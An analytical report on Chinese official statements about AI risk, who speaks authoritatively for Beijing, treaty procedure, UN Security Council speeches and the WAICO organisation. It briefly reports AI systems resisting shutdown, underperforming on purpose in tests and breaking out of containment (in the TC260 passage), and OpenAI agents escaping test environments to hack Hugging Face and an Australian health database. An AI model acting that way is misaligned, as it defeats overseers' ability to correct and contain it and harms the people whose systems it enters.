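# Chinese Government Statements on AI Risk and the Prospects for US-China AI Arms Control

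## Who speaks for China on AI, and what arms control means

Since 2023, Chinese leaders, ministries and ambassadors have publicly warned that artificial intelligence could escape human control, and they have called for a global framework to govern it. The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, so an agreement that left out either of them would achieve little. No treaty between them limits the AI that either may build, but in September 2026 their governments held what Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, called "the first AI Dialogue". They also agreed to set up a direct line for communicating about AI incidents, the AI incident channel. *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) summarises a *Newsweek* interview in which Xie described both.

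Arms control means agreed limits on building, testing, deploying or using a military capability, usually with a way to check compliance, known as verification. Whether the Chinese statements point towards arms control for AI depends on who made them and what kind of promise they contain, and both are easy to misjudge.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because these models keep changing, a treaty could not simply list the ones it covers. It would need a measurable proxy for capability, and the obvious candidate is compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips.

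Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It differs from misuse, where the system does what its operator wants but the operator wants something harmful. Chinese officials often mention the two together, but not always. In July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president and the head of its Communist Party, asked for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for laws against malicious use, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns for international limits on AI. Xie told *Newsweek* that the November round of talks with the Americans would be about "misuse and abuse", a description that leaves out loss of control. To illustrate what loss of control might look like, MIRI cites a September 2026 framework from TC260, the committee that sets China's AI standards, which discusses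 industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, underperformed on purpose in tests, or broke out of containment.

### Whose words count

Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, judges the authority of an official comment by its issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* applies this rule to the press, and it works for speeches and documents too. The Party is at the top of the hierarchy. Under the National People's Congress's *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the Party leads all foreign relations, a "central leading body" makes the policy, and the Foreign Ministry conducts it. A senior foreign policy official said in a text translated by the Washington think tank CSIS that diplomatic authority "lies with the Party Central Committee".

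| Who is speaking | What the words carry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, then other leaders by rank | The settled position of Party and state | Xi at the World AI Conference, July 2026 |
| Party theory journals | What the Party wants its officials to think about | *Qiushi* essay on an "intelligence explosion", November 2026 |
| State Council and Foreign Ministry documents | Government policy in writing | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 |
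| Ambassadors | The approved line, fitted to a foreign audience | Xie Feng in *Newsweek*, September 2026 |
| Foreign Ministry spokespeople | The approved line, in answer to a reporter | Guo Jiakun on AI risk, September 2026 |
| State media commentary | Anything from the Party's own voice to a newspaper's | *Global Times* editorial on Taiwan, after the 2016 US election |
| Scholars | Their own views, within what the state tolerates | Yi Zeng on human extinction, July 2023 |

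The second row is the debatable one. *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published an essay in November 2026 warning that AI could threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) gives two readings of it in *Trump on superintelligence*. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers may see only the journal's own view, with no change of policy behind it. Both readings can be right, because a text can be good evidence of the Party's thinking without committing anyone to anything.

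The third row matters more for commitments because the Party leadership and the State Council (China's cabinet) give orders to ministries, whereas *Qiushi* does not. *Ambiguity and clarity in China's adaptive policy communication*, a study of nearly 5,000 central directives from 1978 to 2017, describes such directives as carrying "the collective authority of the entire central leadership". Not every official document has that weight. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun described the TC260 framework as a set of updated risk categories and recommendations.

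Foreign readers have the most trouble with state media. An editorial in *People's Daily* represents the views of the Party's Central Committee, which sponsors the paper. *Global Times* belongs to the same group but is a commercial, mass-market title, and Miller holds that nothing in it is authoritative in any meaningful sense. After President-elect Donald Trump took a call from Taiwan's president, *The Guardian* based a headline about China taking the island by force on a *Global Times* editorial. The China Project cites this case as a warning. 88 Bar's *Decoding the ‘voice of China’ through media reports* describes a similar case from Hillary Clinton's trip to Asia, when *Global Times* published a caustic comment but a vice foreign minister, who was a better guide to the leadership's views, made a milder one.

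When an outlet quotes an official, the statement carries the official's authority rather than the outlet's. *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (Global Times, 2026) reports the Foreign Ministry's position by quoting Guo on the new dialogue with Washington. A reporter had asked whether two-way talks meant a change of approach, and Guo answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the Americans. An interview in a foreign magazine needs a little more care, because no Chinese official has vetted the published wording.

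Scholars rank last, even when they hold state posts or speak from an official platform. In July 2023 Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, also addressed the Council on AI, but he spoke much more mildly, asking for a "stop button". Only Zhang was stating China's position. MIRI's memo lists leaders, diplomats and academics together without ranking them, and its most alarming lines are mostly from the academics. Those lines still matter, because Yi and others like him help lead China's AI safety institute and officials may well listen to them, but these scholars cannot tell a foreign government what China will do.

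### What an ambassador can commit to

Chinese ambassadors have little room to improvise. A 2023 law passed by the National People's Congress put embassies and UN missions under the overall leadership of the Foreign Ministry, which lists running them among its duties. Custom also constrains diplomats. The journalist Peter Martin, who wrote a history of them, calls them "consequential messengers" in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Peter Martin* (2022). They keep to their talking points even when they know that a foreign audience dislikes what they are saying. Zhou Enlai, the first foreign minister, drilled his subordinates in the phrase "diplomatic authority is limited". In The Wire China's *Peter Martin on China's Civilian Army* (2021), Martin says the rule that diplomats ask permission before they act goes back to 1949. A few senior diplomats with good standing at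 home have taken slightly more freedom, mostly in how they presented a policy.

In the autumn of 2026, three Chinese officials made statements on AI that were close to what Xi had said in July. On 15 September Guo spoke of safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control". Two weeks later Xie told *Newsweek* that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes". Xinhua (2026) reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* that on 23 October Wang Yi, the foreign minister and a member of the Politburo, called for AI development to stay "under human control" and proposed joint discussion of global rules. Wang did not repeat Xie's image of brakes in that report. Treating the three statements as independent evidence would count one decision several times, but the repetition does show that the line has approval from above.

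International law separates agreeing on a treaty's wording from agreeing to be bound by it. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), an ambassador may adopt the text of a treaty with the host country without any special document, and a representative at the United Nations may do the same for a text adopted there. To bind the state, an ambassador ordinarily needs a written authorisation called "full powers". Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers do not need one.

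Chinese law gives ambassadors slightly more freedom to sign treaties but strictly controls the steps before and after signing. *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), the treaty procedure law of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, lets an ambassador negotiate and sign a treaty with the host country without full powers, unless the two sides agree otherwise. But the State Council must approve the Chinese draft beforehand, and negotiators must refer any major change back to it. Treaties of a political nature then go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which decides whether to ratify them. China Justice Observer's *China promulgates regulations for conclusion of international treaties* describes later measures that set time limits for several of these steps.

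So Xie could in principle sign an AI treaty in Washington, but he could not settle its terms, and Beijing would still have to ratify any treaty of importance. While ratification was pending, his signature would oblige China not to act to defeat the treaty's purpose. In an interview, which creates no such obligation, an ambassador can report what the leaders agreed, explain it, or invite the other side to go further.

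Modest arrangements can follow a shorter process. Under the 1990 law, a ministry can conclude an agreement within its own remit, and must refer it to the State Council only if the matter is of major importance or involves another department's powers.

### Four levels of undertaking

Governments can promise each other very different things about AI, and newspapers tend to call all of them agreements.

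The weakest kind of commitment is a declared principle, a statement of what should happen, such as "AI should always remain under human control." A country gives up little by saying this, and no inspector could prove that it had broken the principle.

A confidence-building measure is a practical step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side may build. The AI incident channel is one such measure, and it would leave both countries free to build more powerful agents. If an AI agent running on servers in one country broke into a hospital network in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack.

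Under a limit on conduct, the parties agree not to use a technology in a particular way but remain free to own it. They might agree, for example, never to use AI to attack each other's power grids. Such a limit is hard to verify because it may be unclear who committed a violation, and the means of committing one remain legal.

Capability limits are the most restrictive form of arms control because they cover what a party may build or possess at all. The United States and China might agree, for example, that nobody on their territory will train a model with more than a fixed amount of compute. This is the nearest equivalent to the missile ceilings in the US-Soviet treaties, and it would require both countries to let outsiders check their chips and data centres.

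Arms control in the proper sense means limits on conduct or capability that both sides have accepted. A promise can concern conduct without being such a limit. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, but their agreement was a shared declaration with no means of checking compliance.

A binding limit would also be subject to a clause in China's 2023 Foreign Relations Law, under which the country's application of a treaty must not undermine its sovereignty, national security or public interests. The clause would be a poor defence for breaking a treaty, because parties to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties cannot use domestic law to justify a breach. China is more likely to invoke it during negotiations, when someone proposes inspections.

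### Three objects of control

AI arms control may mean limits on AI in nuclear command, on AI in conventional weapons, or on the most capable models themselves.

AI in nuclear command is the narrowest of these. It involves few systems, all owned by governments. The worry is that software might launch weapons on its own, or might give commanders a false warning that leaves them no time to think. The remedy under discussion is human control, which means requiring that people, not an AI system, make a given decision. Chinese officials also use the phrase more loosely. When Wang said he wanted AI development to stay under human control, he was talking about avoiding loss of control in general.

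AI in conventional weapons includes drones that pick their own targets and software that recommends strikes. Zhang Jun had this in mind in 2023 when he spoke of preventing "autonomous machine killing". The technology is already spreading through armed forces, and it is hard to tell whether a system is helping a soldier or replacing one. Chinese diplomats who discuss these weapons are also speaking about another institution's equipment. The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces and, under the 2023 law, runs military exchanges with other countries.

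Frontier AI development is different because most of the developers are companies, the same model can write software or help plan a cyberattack, and developers could lose control of a model in a laboratory with no weapon involved. A complete ban on AI in nuclear command would not reduce the danger of losing control in this way.

Official accounts do not always make clear which of the three the parties discussed. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Bessent's remark concerns military AI, but Trump's could refer to almost anything. China's published summary of the meeting was short and gave little more detail, as jacquesthibs notes, so the details of both remarks rest on the American account.

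### Main events, 2017 to November 2026

The dates up to July 2026 are in MIRI's memo. The source for the last entry is *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (People's Daily, 2026).

- 2017: The State Council issues its New Generation AI Development Plan.
- 18 July 2023: Ambassador Zhang Jun addresses the UN Security Council on AI.
- October 2023: The Foreign Ministry publishes the Global AI Governance Initiative.
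- November 2023: China and the United States both sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.
- November 2024: Xi and Biden agree that AI should not control nuclear weapons.
- 26 July 2025: China proposes a new global AI cooperation organisation, the later WAICO.
- 17 July 2026: Xi speaks on AI governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.
- Late September 2026: Xi visits the United States, and the two sides agree to set up the AI incident channel.
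- 16 November 2026: *Qiushi* publishes its essay on an "intelligence explosion".
- 19 November 2026: Xi and Trump meet in Shenzhen.
- 24 November 2026: Ambassador Fu Cong speaks on AI and conflict at the Security Council.

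## What Chinese envoys have told the United Nations, 2023 to 2026

Since July 2023, Chinese envoys have addressed the UN Security Council on AI, or on new technology more broadly, at least six times. Ambassadors gave five of these speeches and a vice foreign minister gave the other. The meetings were briefings and debates, where envoys read out positions instead of negotiating a text. The speeches are therefore good evidence of China's official position, but poor evidence of what it would sign.

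The table compares three of the Council speeches with an interview that China's ambassador to Russia gave to a news agency.

| Speaker and date | Danger named | Remedy asked for | Demand on other states | Limit offered on China's own AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Jun, 18 July 2023 | AI running away from people; terrorist misuse; machines that kill on their own | Testing, warning systems, a way for people to stop a system | End "small clubs" and technological barriers | None |
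| Zhang Hanhui, 14 April 2025 | American AI that nobody keeps in check | Ethics first, AI under control, as in China | By implication, that Washington rein in its companies | None reported; cites existing Chinese rules |
| Fu Cong, 23 September 2026 | Risks within AI and from its use; criminal misuse; an arms race | Regulation, emergency response, a global framework | Stop making countries choose sides | None reported |
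| Fu Cong, 24 November 2026 | AI and unmanned systems escalating conflicts | Governance through the UN and its Charter | Stop stretching "national security" and erecting barriers | None reported |

### Zhang Jun and the runaway horse

Britain chaired the UN Security Council's first debate on AI on 18 July 2023. According to the Council's official English record, *9381st meeting* (2023), UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, inspired by models such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also asked states to finish negotiations by 2026 on a ban on weapons that work without human control. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador, replied that many of Guterres's proposals "deserve our study", but he endorsed neither idea. He wanted governments to talk widely and explore "guiding principles", and he described his own suggestions as preliminary.

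In his best-known lines, early in the speech, Zhang said that AI's effects might exceed what people can grasp, so governments needed ethical rules and laws to keep the technology from bolting like a wild horse. He also asked for systems to warn of risks and respond to them, testing throughout an AI system's life, and a guarantee that people could halt the system at critical moments. He said governments should ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur".

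These are safeguards on particular systems. A developer could give every model a working off switch and still build more powerful ones. Zhang did not ask governments to slow down, and towards the end he said that China would "continue to prioritize development". He came closest to a limit on capability when he told leading technology companies to avoid developing or using risky technologies that might do serious harm. But he gave no threshold for what counted as risky. Most of the leading companies were American at the time, and he did not commit China to restraining its own.

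Two smaller countries asked for more than China did that day. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said that states should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. Ecuador's ambassador wanted a legally binding international framework. Zhang left each country free to set up a governance system suited to its own conditions.

The English translations of Ambassador Zhang's remarks differ. In the Chinese mission's text, which an American archive keeps as *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, he asks for a "stop button" and accuses "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. The UN's translators wrote "pause button" and "certain developed countries". The Security Council's Chinese record has 停止键, which means "stop key", so "stop button" is the more accurate translation. The other phrase, 个别发达国家, can refer to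 one developed country or to a few.

Both English versions also omit a reference to US policy. In Chinese, Zhang opposed every form of "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙), the Biden administration's phrase for its controls on technology exports. The translators replaced it with "exclusive clubs", so an English reader could take the sentence for a general plea for openness.

### Fu Cong before the 2026 meetings

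Fu Cong had taken over from Zhang by October 2024. That December, the United States arranged a ministerial briefing on AI, which the United Nations' *Ministerial-level briefing on artificial intelligence (AI)* describes as a signature event of the US Council presidency. Fu spoke there about access to AI. China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024) opens with his remark that AI is not a pie for a small group to divide. He also opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" and the practice of imposing rules written by a few on others.

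Beijing sent Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, to the next big debate, in September 2025. *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Ma said the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI and credited Xi with setting the course. In May 2026 Fu returned to the subject of access, addressing a group of UN members that works on AI "capacity-building", meaning help for poorer countries to develop and use the technology. He told them that global governance must keep pace with the times (*Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2026).

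### The Council turns to loss of control

*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls the Security Council's meeting of 23 September 2026 its first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The meeting followed an incident in July in which agents built by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database.

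France, which chaired the meeting, had invited the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three companies. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that they spoke directly about control. Bengio named loss of control as one of three major threats and asked for a shared system for reporting AI incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models.

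Amodei's list is closer to arms control than anything in the published accounts of Fu's speech. In Xinhua's Chinese summary, Fu speaks of risks that are "endogenous" to AI (内生) and risks that derive from it (衍生). Loss of control would fit under "endogenous", but the summary does not mention it. Fu asked governments to keep improving regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and to crack down on terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs that misuse AI. He wanted every country to act cautiously on military AI, avoid miscalculation and an arms race, and leave the final decision to people. He also called for a global framework with broad consensus at an early date, and invited more states to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the Shanghai-based body that China had launched.

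Fu may have said more than that, because Xinhua certainly cut part of the speech. A fuller extract from the state broadcaster CCTV appears in 界面新闻's *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* ("China stresses that AI development should not be politicised", 2026). In it, Fu says that exclusive "small circles" serve the attempts of certain big powers to monopolise technology and seek digital hegemony. Xinhua kept his criticism of the harm small circles do but cut the references to monopoly and hegemony. The main news agency may have run the gentler version because Xi was travelling to Washington for a state visit that week, or the cuts may have been routine. Chinese readers could find the harsher lines online the same day.

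Fu seemed accommodating compared with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who warned in reply that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, Kratsios also said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted states to write rules together within the UN, much as Fu did. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must control AI but said that each state should choose its own controls.

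Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) accurately describes the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to the market, but nobody has tested China's position. Because Washington refused global guardrails, Fu could call for a global framework without having to say what China would give up under it.

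### November 2026

Fu spoke again on 24 November, five days after Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. The debate was about resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change, and covered other technologies as well as AI. According to Xinhua, Fu said that AI and unmanned systems could help keep the peace but could also escalate conflicts. He wanted states to follow the UN Charter, and opposed using technological advantage to violate another country's sovereignty or interfere in its affairs.

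Most of his requests to other governments concerned access to technology. He asked them to protect every country's "legitimate rights" to use technology for peaceful purposes and to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security". He named no country in Xinhua's account, but Washington cites national security as its reason for restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also grants a right to peaceful use. It allows countries without nuclear weapons to use nuclear energy, and in return they agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. Fu claimed a right to the peaceful use of AI but did not say what duty should come with it.

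### What moved in three years

By 2026 Chinese envoys had moved beyond exploring principles. In 2023 Zhang asked for discussion, although he also quoted an official paper from that February on the need for an international mechanism and a governance framework. By 2026 Fu wanted the framework soon and could point to an organisation that already existed. The envoys' wording also gave the UN a slightly larger role, changing from a "central coordinating role" (中心协调作用) to the "main channel" (主渠道).

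The relative emphasis on development and safety also shifted. Zhang spoke of balancing the two but ended by putting development first. Fu opened his September speech by giving them equal weight. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so the slogan can refer to anything from a faulty model to a foreign threat. A change in its wording is therefore at best a modest sign of a change in China's position.

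The complaint about barriers changed more in substance. In 2023 Zhang objected that American restrictions unfairly held back other countries' development. Fu repeated that argument in September 2026 and added that splitting the world into camps would produce clashing technical standards and incompatible systems, which would pose a serious hidden danger to global security. His argument implies that export controls are themselves a safety risk. Fu has a point, since two blocs with separate standards would find it harder to share warnings or compare test results. But a country can share its test results without buying the other's chips, so his argument does not establish that the controls are a safety risk.

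The envoys' language on weapons became more conventional. Zhang had wanted to ensure that machines never killed on their own. Fu spoke of humans making the final decision and of avoiding an arms race, which Zhang had not mentioned. Neither asked armies to give up AI. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University (2026).

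The envoys' other positions hardly changed between 2023 and 2026. In both years they wanted a bigger voice for developing countries, a leading role for the UN, respect for national sovereignty and an end to technological barriers. None of them is on record offering to cap the size of a Chinese model, delay the release of one or open a Chinese laboratory to outsiders. Their demands on all countries, including the one about human decisions in war, apply to China too, but remain declared principles. The emergency response and cross-border cooperation that Fu asked for would be confidence-building measures if governments set them up.

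### Appeal and accusation

Zhang Hanhui, China's ambassador to Russia, gave the harshest version of the warning. On 14 April 2025 he told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that profit largely determined how AI developed in the United States, and that Washington had left the technology unchecked to stay dominant. He cited American chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, and the explosion of a Cybertruck in Las Vegas early that year, which he called the first attack planned with ChatGPT. He said the Las Vegas case proved that uncontrolled technology could become "a disaster for human civilization". The word "doom" appears in TASS's headline, *Uncontrolled AI growth in US could doom humanity*, but not in the ambassador's quoted remarks.

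Zhang Hanhui's examples do not support his conclusion. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager is a dangerous product, and a man who plans an explosion with ChatGPT is misusing the tool, but in neither case did an AI system escape from the people running it. Zhang Jun had worried about people losing control of the technology itself. Zhang Hanhui, the ambassador in Moscow, used "control" in a different sense, complaining that a government had failed to regulate its companies. The two problems are related, since an unsupervised company is more likely to build something it cannot stop, but he did not make that argument to TASS.

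He also suggested that China already had the remedy. He said China put ethics first and kept AI under control, citing its safety requirements for generative AI services and its AI Safety Governance Framework, both from 2024. These are Chinese documents that Beijing can rewrite whenever it likes, so they give other countries no guarantee.

Zhang Jun's warning about a runaway horse was an appeal to all countries, since any of them could lose control of AI and all of them had to help restrain it. Zhang Hanhui's warning was an accusation. He described the United States as the cause of the danger and China's own conduct as the remedy, which leaves Washington with a demand to behave better and nothing to negotiate. Xie Feng, speaking in Washington, made an appeal when he called for jointly installed brakes.

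Audience explains much of the difference. Russia had already made similar accusations in the Council's 2023 debate, when its delegate, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said that the main threat was not AI itself but its unscrupulous champions in the so-called advanced democracies. Zhang Hanhui was telling Russians what their own government had been saying for two years. American diplomats make pointed remarks too. In the same debate, the American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, said that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people", which was evidently aimed at China although he did not name it.

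One speech can also serve both uses, and readers then pick the half they want. MIRI's memo quotes Zhang Jun's horse and stop button as a promising signal but omits his attack on technological hegemony. The South China Morning Post's *China hits out at 'a certain country'* put that attack in its headline. Both quoted him correctly, but anyone who read only one would have misjudged the speech.

While still ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun also told a panel of senior diplomats at home that China should do more "forward-looking" AI research, because the technology had become a major focus of competition between powers. He also called for more regulation and cited the United States as a warning because companies there controlled so much of the technology, Zhao Ziwen reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Zhang Hanhui therefore did not originate the criticism of corporate America. Although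 Zhang Jun feared a runaway technology, he did not ask his own country to slow down.

The warnings may still be sincere. A Chinese official can believe both that AI may escape human control and that Washington uses security as a pretext for holding China back. Both beliefs would matter in a negotiation. If American negotiators proposed to limit frontier AI by rationing the chips that China can buy, their Chinese counterparts would see the proposal as one of the technological barriers that Zhang Jun and Fu Cong have condemned since 2023. Limits that applied equally to both countries would be harder to dismiss on those grounds.

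## China's proposals for a global AI governance framework

When Fu Cong asked the Security Council for a global framework in September 2026, China had been proposing one for nearly three years. The proposal combines AI safety rules with help for developing countries to obtain and use AI. Only the safety rules could limit what a country builds, so their share of the proposal matters for arms control. Between 2023 and 2026, Chinese leaders made the offer of help steadily more specific and founded an organisation to deliver it, but their safety proposals stayed general.

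### The Initiative of October 2023

China's Foreign Ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative on 20 October 2023, twelve days before the Bletchley summit in Britain. It is still the basic Chinese text on the subject, and China (2025) submitted it again two years later as a contribution to a UN panel on science and technology in Geneva. In the opening paragraphs, the ministry describes AI as a source of huge opportunities and unpredictable risks, and asks governments to give development and security equal weight.

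The ministry wanted a system of safety tests graded by risk. It also said developers should keep AI under human control and build systems that other people can review, monitor and trace. In a different passage, which MIRI quotes, the ministry encouraged using AI to prevent AI risks, which may be good advice but means building more AI.

The ministry said every country, large or small, has an equal right to develop and use AI. It objected to monopolies and exclusive blocs, much as Zhang Jun had at the Security Council three months earlier.

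In the Initiative's most ambitious sentence, China said it would support discussions within the UN on establishing an international body "to govern AI". Supporting discussions is a small promise, but a body that governs AI could, at least in principle, set limits. The body China later founded has "cooperation" in its name and is outside the UN.

### Davos and Shanghai, 2025

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Chinese vice premier Ding Xuexiang said that if governments allowed "reckless competition among countries" to continue, the world would see a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He wanted all countries and the relevant international organisations to discuss "robust rules" for AI under the UN, so that the technology would be a treasure cave and not a Pandora's box.

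Ding blamed the danger on countries racing each other to build AI, whereas Zhang Jun had compared the technology to a runaway horse. Ding's view is the closest of these statements to the thinking behind arms control, because if the race is the danger, the obvious remedy is for the countries in it to hold back. However, Ding did not say what they should stop doing, and in MIRI's extract he did not mention that China was one of them.

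The next two statements both came on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual trade fair and policy meeting in Shanghai. Li Qiang, China's premier, asked countries to form a governance framework with "broad consensus as soon as possible". Xi and Fu repeated this call in almost the same words a year later, in 2026. Li also warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

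The other statement was the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which is mostly about development. Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* translates passages on clean power, data centres and a "unified computing power standard system", all meant to help countries in the Global South build and use AI suited to their own conditions. Safety governance is the tenth of the plan's thirteen headings. In that section, the Foreign Ministry renewed its call for a widely recognised safety framework but did not specify what rules the framework would contain.

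The plan also includes a transnational open-source community, where the aims of widening access and keeping AI safe can conflict. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them. For a poor country, this is about the cheapest access to AI available. But a developer who has published a model cannot stop users from removing its safeguards or recall it if it later proves dangerous. The plan calls for open-source platforms to be "safe and reliable", but that phrase does not establish who would decide that a model was too dangerous to publish.

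### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi gave the proposal its highest-level endorsement a year later, at the same conference. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) offered four "observations", on innovation, safety, culture and global governance. In the one on safety, he said governments should use laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and keep AI "always under human control". In his closing remarks, he said that AI was advancing "at a staggering speed" and that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

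Xi's statement was unusually direct for a head of state. The four tools he named (laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response) are ordinary regulatory tools that any government could adopt at home without a treaty. The last three mostly deal with AI systems that already exist. A law could also forbid building a system, but Xi did not say what the laws should prohibit.

Fu also used the safety passage to complain about access. Immediately after calling for human control, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He repeated the first phrase when he returned to the Security Council in November, and an American official would hear it as a complaint about chip controls.

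Xi said that China's own regulation would let "this fine steed of AI" gallop with both speed and stability. Zhang, by contrast, compared AI to a horse that bolts.

His offers to developing countries came with numbers:

- 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years.
- AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.
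- A Chinese weather-warning system, MAZU, for 30 countries.

The amounts are modest. The training places come to seven or eight per country each year if shared evenly among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN. But anyone can check in 2031 whether China has provided them, which isn't possible for the safety passage because it contains no figure, date or responsible body.

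| Statement | On safety rules | On access to technology | Where the detail lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | Tests graded by risk, human control, talks on a UN institution | Equal right to develop and use AI, no blocs or monopolies | Fairly even |
| Ding, January 2025 | "Robust rules" under the UN to restrain reckless competition | Little in the passage MIRI quotes | Safety, in outline |
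| Li, July 2025 | A framework with broad consensus, soon | AI must not be an "exclusive game" | Neither |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | A widely recognised safety framework | Power, data centres, computing standards, open source | Access |
| Xi, July 2026 | Four instruments, measures against loss of control | Training places, regional centres, weather warnings | Access |

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) gives safety more prominence. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, points out that safety was one of Xi's four pillars, and that the conference chair's statement also referred to a safety "bottom line" and to cooperation against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. Xiao is right that safety had a secure place on the agenda by 2026, but the agenda did not specify anything developers should do differently.

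### WAICO

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is the only part of the proposal that rests on a treaty. China proposed it in July 2025 but did not win formal approval that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members signed the treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. Besides China, they were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries.

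CCTV News (2026) reported that eight more countries signed the agreement at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania. By November, China's Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Russian government published its acceptance twelve days later. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, reports that Russia's foreign ministry will notify the Chinese government of the decision. Beijing therefore presumably keeps the agreement's official records.

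The United States is not a member of WAICO, and its absence matters more for frontier AI than the other 38 signatures do. In a *People's Daily* interview translated by Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese policy, Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who works on AI governance, said that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to develop the largest models. If Xue is right, a WAICO limit on frontier models would restrain only one member, China, which has little reason to accept such a limit while its main rival stays outside.

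#### Powers

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a post-Soviet communications body, lists similar objectives: more cooperation, wider access to AI technologies and services, and safe, ethical AI.

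These aims are very broad, so the planned work is a better guide to what the organisation will do. Three days after the signing, Xinhua set out three tasks for it. Its priority will be capacity-building, through training, technical cooperation and joint research. It will also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage them to build open-source projects together. Its third task will be to support the UN and promote a fair system of global governance.

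In 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said the World AI Cooperation Organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Those guidelines would not have been binding either, but they would have been a start on safety rules. The closest task in Xinhua's later list is sharing best practice and building agreement on policy, as a basis for technical and industrial cooperation.

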